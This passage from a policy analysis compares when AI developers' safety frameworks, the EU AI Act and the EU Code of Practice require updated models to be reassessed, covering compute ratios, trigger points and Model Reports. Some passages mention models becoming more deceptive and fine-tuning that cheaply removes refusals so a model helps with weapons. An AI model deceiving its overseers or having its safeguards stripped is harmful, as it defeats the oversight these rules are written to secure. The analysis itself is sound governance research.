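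Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out two levels of testing. Microsoft runs general benchmarks on any model covered by the EU, California or New York rules, and on any model it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing used for the original. It conducts a deeper assessment if the model shows frontier capabilities, and again if the deployed model's risk profile materially changes.

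The one-third rule applies to other companies' models as well as Microsoft's own. If Microsoft does not know how much computing another company used, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the trigger at about 3.3 × 10^24. The framework does not specify whether separate rounds of fine-tuning are added together. If the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations and Microsoft fine-tuned it three times, using 10^24 each time, each round would be a sixth of the original and would not trigger the tests alone. Added together, the rounds would reach half of the original, and the third would trigger the tests.

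As a backstop, Microsoft repeats the benchmarks at least every six months for models that its framework covers, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It also avoids benchmarks on which the best models typically score 70% or more. This reduces the problem Anthropic had with its older tests of AI research, which had become too easy for recent models.

In its framework of June 30, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between full assessments, it may run smaller tests when it releases an updated model, when a serious incident occurs, when a new use or integration materially increases risk, or when the basis for accepting the risks has materially changed. The wording closely resembles OpenAI's. In an earlier version, xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with SB 53, but the June text contains no criterion for when a model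 is "substantially modified". A company that updates a model every ten weeks could release about five versions between yearly assessments.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework promises to re-evaluate a deployed model before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" makes this trigger stricter, since Amazon has to test before it knows whether the update made the model more capable. But Amazon decides which updates are "major", and does not state which earlier version it compares them with. It published the framework around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the framework does not address the California phrase. Amazon was still using it in January 2026, when *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of an Amazon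 model.

### How the tests compare

| Developer | Measure of change | Compared with | Gradual change | Changes that leave the weights alone | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether the case for accepting the risk still holds | Last report on the model | Six-monthly check | Covered if they materially increase risk | Leadership decides on deployment; no one named for materiality | Optional |
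| Google DeepMind | Capability gain that could undermine the safety case | Last fully assessed version | Adds up until the next full assessment | No explicit trigger | Unnamed "governance function" | Optional |
| Meta | Computing, risk thresholds and capabilities | For computing, last version with a report | Adds up for computing only | New tools and wider access covered | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Optional |
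| Microsoft | Fine-tuning above one third; benchmarks; risk profile | For fine-tuning, the original model | Six-monthly benchmarks | Six-monthly benchmarks cover tools | Internal decision | Outside experts test or review, depending on risk |
| xAI | Whether the case for accepting the risk still holds | Earlier decision to accept the risk | Yearly assessment | Optional tests if risk materially increases | No one named | None required |
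| Amazon | "Major" updates that could add capability | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Senior leadership decides on launch | Outside red-teamers take part in tests |

If a developer let an existing model run code, and this made the model better at hacking, the reassessment would depend on the developer's policy. Meta lists code execution among the changes that can call for a new report. OpenAI would have to update its report if the tool materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. xAI may run some tests. Microsoft would assess the tool's effect within six months, or sooner if it saw a material change in the model's risk profile.

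Google DeepMind's trigger is harder to apply, because the routine check follows a post-training run and adding a tool does not involve one. The company tries to allow for this by testing models with the kinds of tools developers are likely to build around them. If the earlier tests included code execution, retesting with the new tool may reveal nothing new. Amazon could argue that adding a tool does not change a model's "underlying capabilities".

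If an update made a model more deceptive but no more capable, neither Google DeepMind's two conditions nor Amazon's trigger would apply. OpenAI and xAI could conclude that their basis for accepting the risk had changed, and xAI lists deception among the behaviours it assesses. Meta would have to update its existing report if the change materially altered its risk assessment.

Meta also publishes limits for model behaviour. Once a model has certain capabilities, such as completing most software tasks that take a professional two hours, Meta wants it to score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. If an updated model failed to meet either limit, staff would have a clear reason to reassess it. Meta describes the numbers as illustrative and open to revision, so they are weaker than fixed triggers.

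Meta is also clearer than most about who is responsible. Its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk threshold, and either can ask for more tests or approve deployment. Amazon requires staff to report a model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of developing it, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Neither framework gives an outsider the power to overrule the company.

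### What outsiders can check

To apply one of these tests, an outsider must be able to measure the change and know which earlier version to compare it with. Meta's list of new tools and new types of input or output is the easiest to use. Anyone can see whether a model has gained the ability to run code and whether Meta published a report, and researchers can test whether the model has become better at hacking. Outsiders could still disagree with Meta about whether the improvement was "material", but they would have evidence to argue from.

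Some of Meta's risk thresholds are also specific enough to test. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk from the two main hacking scenarios as moderate or lower. A higher score in any category leads to harder tests and a provisional "high" rating. Outsiders could run similar challenges on a released model, since Meta gives a public benchmark as an example. But their scores might be lower than Meta's, because Meta usually tests a version without safeguards, while the public version may refuse to answer. They could get much closer to Meta's scores with a model whose weights Meta had released.

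Outsiders can partly check Google DeepMind's first condition by comparing benchmark scores, but they also need to know which version last had a full assessment and whether the new release uses the same foundational training run. The second condition depends on whether the company believes its safety case is at risk, which outsiders can't establish just by showing that a model has become better at biology.

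OpenAI's test has a similar problem, although its system cards contain part of the argument that outsiders would need to examine. If OpenAI published the conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting a model's risks, researchers could watch for them after each update. The six-month check leaves less evidence, because OpenAI does not promise to publish a decision that no update is necessary. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reviewed the matter carefully or missed the check.

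Microsoft's one-third rule is the most precise test, but it is one of the hardest for outsiders to apply because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for a particular round of fine-tuning. Like Anthropic's old compute threshold, it would mainly help auditors and others with access to the companies' records.

Time limits are easy to understand, but they help outsiders only if the company publishes what it did. xAI promises to document its yearly assessment but does not promise to publish it. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, but not when it makes a major update, so outsiders might not learn the result of a re-evaluation.

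### Independent comparisons

Independent reviewers have found some of the same weaknesses in the frameworks as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

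That criticism mostly fits the rules on changed models, though Microsoft has a numerical trigger for fine-tuning and Meta names the people who make decisions. None of the six frameworks requires an independent auditor to check whether the company was right to treat an update as minor. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028, but an auditor would have trouble showing that a company had broken a rule under which it "may" run tests.

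METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies what the companies' policies share. It counts twelve developers with published policies, up from one in September 2023. The policies can be compared because they are all built around dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards. But two companies that both promise to reassess a model after a "material" change may mean quite different things by that word.

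Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, one of the new laws, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said it was "confident in our compliance".

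## The EU AI Act: two different tests for systems and models

In the EU AI Act, "substantial modification" is a defined term that applies to AI systems. It leads to a new assessment only when the Act classes the system's use as high-risk, as it does for screening job applicants. Despite the similar wording, it is not equivalent to California's "substantially modified". Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6. Their developers must keep documentation current and manage serious risks throughout the model's life, however small each update is. The European Commission has added a numerical test of how much change matters, but it applies only to companies that modify someone else's model.

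The Act treats a model as one component of a system. A model becomes a system when someone adds the other parts people need to use it, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. A company that makes both has to follow the rules for models and the rules for systems.

### When a high-risk system needs a new assessment

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with these requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Schnurr (2026) explains this definition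 in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, this requirement applies even if the current user keeps the modified system and nobody sells it again. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does the assessment without an outside body. The provider therefore usually decides both whether a change is substantial and whether the changed system passes, although national authorities enforce the rules and can disagree.

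Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The system's purpose has changed, and the new data and video analysis may change its accuracy and risks. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer then becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it.

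Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify. HR might retrain it on the latest 12 months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. Or HR might adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview but not the code or training data.

In another of Schnurr's variants, the vendor replaces the system's general-purpose model with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. A routine point release from Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore oblige a hiring-software company to repeat its conformity assessment. The model's developer would not need one, because it does not provide the hiring system.

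The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret the Act, allows a company doing a new assessment to reuse earlier tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect.

### Changes planned in advance

Some systems keep learning after sale. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system do not require a new assessment if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

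Suppose a vendor states in its initial assessment that its hiring system will retrain itself every month, and that its accuracy for each demographic group will stay within 2 percentage points of the tested figure. If retraining changes one group's accuracy by 1 point, the change is within the plan and needs no new assessment. After a 5-point change, the vendor can't rely on the exemption and has to consider whether the change affects compliance.

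Under the exemption, a provider can avoid many later assessments by describing a wide range of future changes in advance, but it has to assess that whole range at the start. Schnurr describes the choice of range as strategic, because it also determines how much reassessment companies further down the supply chain have to do.

Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that can require a new assessment. Its wording, changes that "may affect" compliance, is broader than the definition in Article 3(23). A cautious provider would probably follow the broader wording.

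The definition works less well when systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second, which sets its thresholds from those scores, to raise an alarm if patients deteriorate afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, and it may miss patients who are deteriorating even though nobody has modified it.

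The test can also miss gradual change. Article 3(23) refers back to the initial assessment, so in principle small changes add up. But a provider may judge each update separately and find none substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, could consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, but also warns about the cost to companies. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.

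### The new dates for high-risk systems

These rules have little practical effect yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 43(4), but a conformity assessment tests compliance with the postponed requirements, so there is nothing to assess until they apply.

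Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until someone makes a "significant" change to their design. A vendor that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment, but would have to meet all the requirements if it significantly redesigned the system in January 2028. This gives vendors a reason not to redesign old systems, even if the redesign would make them safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

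### General-purpose models: the duty never stops

The rules for general-purpose models do not depend on the Article 3(23) test. Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to write technical documentation, including the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, and separate documentation to companies that build systems on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

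Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models, these developers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

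Neither article states how large a change must be before the provider has to act. The European Commission addressed this in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider later develops from that run to be part of the same model, whether before or after release. Throughout the lifecycle, the provider must keep the documentation current and continuously assess systemic risk.

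Giving a model a new name or version number therefore doesn't make it a new model. If a developer applies six months of reinforcement learning to last year's pre-trained model and sells the result under a new name, EU law still treats it as the same model. The developer can't argue that its duties ended with the old version, or that the update was too small to matter.

Google DeepMind uses the same boundary for what counts as one model, but its framework requires a full assessment of a later version only if that version meets two conditions. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to assess continues for later versions of the same model.

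The lifecycle rule doesn't specify how thorough the assessment of each update must be. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions", in proportion to the risk. A developer could reasonably run light tests on a minor update and a full set on a major one, but it would need a way to distinguish the two. The EU's Code of Practice provides one in its rules on updating Model Reports.

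The guidelines contain two more specific triggers. First, a provider whose model starts below 10^25 operations must keep counting as it trains the model further, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. For example, if pre-training took 8 × 10^24 operations and later reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify. Second, a provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

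The lifecycle rule can also delay compliance. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this grace period to a model's whole lifecycle. On a plain reading, a developer could upgrade such a model in 2026 and keep the grace period, because the upgraded version is still the same model. A high-risk system, however, loses its exemption if it is significantly redesigned.

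### When an outside modifier becomes a provider

Many companies fine-tune another developer's model for their own products. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, so the Commission had to decide. It treats the company as the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

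For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^24 operations, about 7% of the original training compute, is well below that threshold.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose above 10^23.

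| Original model | Training operations | Line for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Systemic risk | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Other | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback produces odd results. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the first model in the table is below the line if it knows the original figure, but above it if it has to use the fallback. For the second model, the line based on the original figure is 30 times the fallback. A company that knows that figure could use 9 × 10^25 operations without meeting the criterion, even though this is nine times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. Microsoft uses the same fraction and fallback in its framework to decide when fine-tuning requires new tests.

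Even known thresholds are approximate, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are off by as much as 30%. If a model's reported figure is 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the true one-third threshold could be from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. The guidelines also do not explain whether successive modifications count together. If one company adds 20% of the original model's training compute and a second company then adds another 20%, each stays under a third, although the final model has had 40% more training than the original.

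When a modifier becomes a provider, its duties depend on the original model. If that model had no systemic risk, the modifier has to document only its own changes and training data. If it had systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties, so it must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the modified model's risks.

Who made the modification also matters. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers fine-tune some models through its own service without giving them the weights. The Commission notes that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases. If so, the change could count as the original provider's own development, and that provider would keep the continuing duties.

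### Why the Commission chose a ratio

The Commission uses computing power mainly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It concedes that the computing power used in training is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and plans to keep looking for alternatives. It expects a modification above the threshold to change a model enough that regulators and other companies will need new documentation. It also argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect systemic risk.

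The reason for a ratio rather than a fixed number comes from how training costs scale. For large models of the usual design, computing is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the weights) in use and D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens, or pieces of words. A modifier trains the same model, so P is the same in both calculations and cancels out:

C(modification) / C(original) ≈ D(modification) / D(original)

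The one-third rule therefore tests, in effect, whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission wanted to treat models equally regardless of size. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, training on the same new data might put the modifier of a large model above it and the modifier of a small model below it.

The Commission also wanted the threshold to be high. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson, who pointed out that many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own. Those that make only small changes "should not be unduly burdened", the spokesperson said.

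### What a computing ratio can miss

The amount of training used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Teaching a model to refuse certain requests does not remove what it learned about biology or software in pre-training, so someone who wants dangerous answers only has to undo the refusals. That can take far less training than teaching the model the subject.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens. The training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 10^25. Another company then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies with harmful requests. This takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 operations, a millionth of the original training. The modified model might now help with a weapon that the original would have refused to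 discuss, but the company would have to do over 300,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

A modifier could add a dangerous ability by fine-tuning a model on a small, specialised collection of laboratory protocols or hacking techniques. Connecting an unchanged model to new tools takes no training. Schnurr includes added tools, new system prompts and reconfigured filters among the changes that can alter a high-risk system's risks, but that list concerns systems rather than models. A company that connects someone else's model to hacking tools may not have modified the model, and may not be offering a system for any of the Act's high-risk uses, so neither of the EU's tests clearly applies.

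Harmless changes can also exceed the threshold. A company that used half as much computing as the original training to improve a model's translation into 40 languages would exceed it, even if the model had become no more dangerous.

The one-third computing ratio only indicates when a change is significant. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could argue that a company becomes the provider if it removes a model's refusals, however little computing it used. But the Commission's own questions and answers weaken this argument, because they state that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A small company that relied on that sentence would have a strong complaint if the Commission later treated it as a provider.

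A better defence is that the original provider is already responsible for modifications that use little compute. If it cannot foresee the effects of a very large modification, the implication is that it can foresee those of smaller ones and should cover them in its own continuing assessment. Anthropic and Meta already test versions of their models without some or all of the usual safeguards. Relying on the original provider works reasonably well when it keeps the weights on its own servers and can stop a customer's fine-tuning. It works much less well when anyone can download the weights, because the provider can't recall the copies, even though it may have predicted that people would remove the model's refusals.

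### The April 2025 draft

The Commission consulted on an earlier version of the guidelines from April 22 to May 22, 2025. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* applied the same fixed thresholds to original developers and outside modifiers.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own large modification | A "distinct model" above a fixed line | Always the same model |
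| Outside modifier, model with systemic risk | Above about 3 × 10^24 operations | Above a third of the original computing |
| Outside modifier, other models | Above about 3 × 10^21 operations | Above a third of the original computing |
| Status of the number | Presumption | Indicative criterion |
| Modification that takes a model past 10^25 | Modifier takes on systemic-risk duties | No separate rule |

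The first row matters most for large developers. Under the draft, a developer that used 5 × 10^24 operations to improve its own systemic-risk model after pre-training would presumptively have created a distinct model, which would need its own documentation and risk assessment. This numerical trigger for reassessment was somewhat like the fourfold rule that Anthropic later abandoned. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the computing threshold for new models now applies only to downstream companies. Developers must still assess their own models, now continuously, but they no longer have a fixed point at which a separate assessment is due.

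The last row leaves a gap. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the systemic-risk level of 10^25, and an outside company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, a modifier that knew the original figure would have been presumed responsible for assessing systemic risk. Under the final guidelines, the modifier has used 22% of the original computing, so it does not meet the criterion, even if nobody assessed the original model for systemic risk. The Commission could still argue that passing 10^25 is itself a significant change.

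The AI Office also wrote in the draft that it assumed no downstream modification so far had significantly changed systemic risk. It cited no evidence, and the assumption is hard to accept if removing a model's refusals counts as such a change. The final guidelines omit the sentence and predict only that few modifications will meet the criterion for now, and that more will as companies use more computing power to modify models.

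### Open questions since July 2025

Schnurr finds the rules unclear for companies that modify a model only for their own use, but does not object to the one-third threshold. The Act generally exempts purely internal use, unless the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A model modified for internal use may gradually become essential to a service for customers, and the company may not notice when the exemption ends. The exemption never covers models with systemic risk, so a company that makes a large enough modification to a leading model cannot rely on it.

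It can also be unclear how the Act applies to trials on real users. Developers often send a share of their users to an updated version to compare it with the current one. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it provides a regulated route for such tests only for high-risk systems. When the update is to a general-purpose model already on the market, the provider's duties probably cover the trial version, because under the lifecycle rule it is the same model. It is less clear whether those duties cover a model from a new pre-training run that appears on a public comparison site before its launch.

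The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission promised to revise them as technology changes, but no revision appears to have followed. The Commission's publication page listed none at the start of May 2026, and Schnurr was still citing the July 2025 version in June. The regulation of July 2026 did not change Articles 3(23), 43(4), 53 or 55. In June, the AI Office was also preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr wanted them to list changes that do and do not qualify.

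## The EU Code of Practice: reassessment when the safety justification weakens

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks continuously, but it does not specify which updates need a full assessment. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a rule for the companies that sign it. Each company gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must assess the model again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation is no longer sound. The company makes that judgment first, but since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand its reasoning, test the model and seek a fine. The Office does not appear to have challenged any company's decision that an update was minor.

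### Legal standing and signatories

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, according to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way.

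The Code creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its chapter on the most capable models that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory that ignores one of the Code's triggers has not broken the law by that alone. To fine it, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself, such as a failure to assess systemic risk under Article 55. Breaking the commitment would still be awkward for the company, because it had chosen the Code as its way of complying.

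Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms signatures, includes 21 companies that signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list.

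The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Signatories promise to update this documentation when the facts in it change, including for a new version of the same model, and to keep the earlier versions. Even a fairly small model update can trigger this duty, which involves only paperwork.

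The rules on reassessment are in the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Trigger points for lighter tests

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The signatory chooses these points, and the Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. For example, a company might test after every 10% increase in training compute and again before it gives the model a new tool.

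Measure 1.1 requires the company to describe and justify its trigger points in a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out its overall approach to managing systemic risk. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework or any later version, and each later version must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. California requires a justification only when a developer changes its test. But the public sees less under the Code than under California's law, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

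The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points, but they must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore object to a company that tested only once every five months. The company must also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If the tests, the monitoring or an incident gives cause for concern, the company broadens its assessment or carries out a full one.

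A full assessment takes much more effort than the lighter tests. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Its testers must try to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. For a developer that releases an update every ten weeks, that is 40% of the time between releases. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. The lighter tests need not meet any of these standards.

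Companies do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. If an update affects only a model's hacking ability, the company might therefore need to run new hacking tests but could reuse its earlier analysis of biological weapons.

### Stating in advance what would defeat the justification

Measure 7.2 requires a developer to explain in its Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". Suppose a developer accepts a model's hacking risk because the model fails most simulated attacks, a filter blocks dangerous requests, and only vetted customers can connect the model to outside networks. The conditions would then include the model succeeding in many more simulated attacks, someone finding a reliable way around the filter, and the developer letting anyone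 connect the model to outside networks.

Measure 7.6 turns this list into a reassessment trigger. The company must update the Model Report, and carry out a full assessment to support it, if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed has come true.
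- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance because of further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence, such as a much better method of testing, suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

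This covers far more than new training. Anthropic's trigger for its public models depends on a gain in capability, but under the Code a model can need reassessment even if it has only become more deceptive. The last two examples can apply even if the model hasn't changed. The list doesn't mention loosened safeguards, but it only gives examples, and a developer that relied on a filter to justify the risk would clearly weaken its justification by removing the filter.

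The second example is harder to interpret. A big improvement in translation is a material change in capabilities, which is one of the Code's grounds for an update, but it does not weaken an argument about hacking or weapons. The company could point out that, under the Code, signatories should interpret every measure in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. That is probably the better reading, since the alternative would require a full assessment for improvements that have no bearing on safety.

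The words "reasonable grounds" would help the AI Office in a dispute. Google DeepMind's own criterion depends partly on what the company believes, but under the Code, the AI Office could argue that the company's test results gave it reasonable grounds, even if its staff concluded otherwise. The company could reply that the change was not "material", a word the glossary does not define, although it defines "appropriate", "near miss" and many others.

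The trigger handles gradual change quite well, because the developer has to check its current model against the justification in its latest report. Lighter tests run since that report do not change the justification. In the earlier example, a model scores 50 and gains 4 points with each update. If the developer justified the risk on the basis that the score would stay below 60, the justification fails at the third update, when the score reaches 62.

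The usefulness of the company's conditions depends largely on how specific they are. A condition such as "the hacking score reaches 60" is easy to check, while "capabilities increase significantly" adds almost nothing to Measure 7.6. The AI Office receives the list of conditions when the model is released, so it can object to a vague one before anyone needs to rely on it.

### Deadlines for updated reports

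| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the justification | Full assessment and updated report | Before it releases the change |
| An incident, new evidence or another cause undermines the justification | Full assessment and updated report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" of learning about it |
| Six months pass since the last report on one of the company's most capable models | Full assessment and updated report, with three exceptions | By the end of the six months |
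| The company approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access to it | Within five business days |

The first row has the strictest rule. A company must finish assessing a heavily retrained model before releasing it. This deadline applies only to changes that the company puts on the market. If it upgrades a version that only its own staff use, it has a "reasonable" time to finish the assessment, a term the Code does not define.

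The six-monthly update ensures that a series of minor changes is eventually examined. A company can skip it in three cases: the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report; the company will release a more capable model in less than a month; or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

The first exception is narrower than the one in OpenAI's framework, because it omits the word "materially" and is ruled out by changes in propensities or affordances as well as capabilities. OpenAI signed the Code, so the AI Office could object if the company skipped an update after a small gain in capability or a large increase in users.

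Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the first Model Report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. To make a release easier, the company may deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report. The interim report must include the company's justification, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

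Suppose a company approves an updated report and releases the changed model on the same Monday. It normally has until the following Monday to send the report to the AI Office. If the full delay is added on top of that week, the company would have another three weeks, so the AI Office might not see the test results until four weeks after release. In either case, the company must finish its reasoning before release but does not need the AI Office to approve the report, though the AI Office can disagree with it afterwards.

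### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 lightens the duties for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

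The first route allows comparison with models that nobody assessed under the Code. The drafters' statement lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. A company that launches a small, cheap model today could compare it with one of its own models from that time.

A new model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if it meets three criteria:

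1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference, for example in propensities, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

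A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk, either before release or during later monitoring. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly update. The company also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. According to the glossary, such comparisons are between single versions, so a company can apparently compare an update with the version it replaces.

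Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, so uncertainty should count against the company. This could be a serious obstacle to relying on noisy tests such as Anthropic's capability index, which could not show on its own that two versions differed only negligibly.

In this invented example, a developer fully assessed version 1 of a model in January and wants to release version 1.1 in March. In its January report, it judged the hacking risk acceptable as long as the model's hacking score stayed below 55. The developer runs the same light benchmarks on both versions and can measure each score to within about 1 point. The table lists the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider.

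| Risk | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Other known differences | Similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 62 | 61 | None | Yes |
| Hacking | 48 | 56 | None | No |
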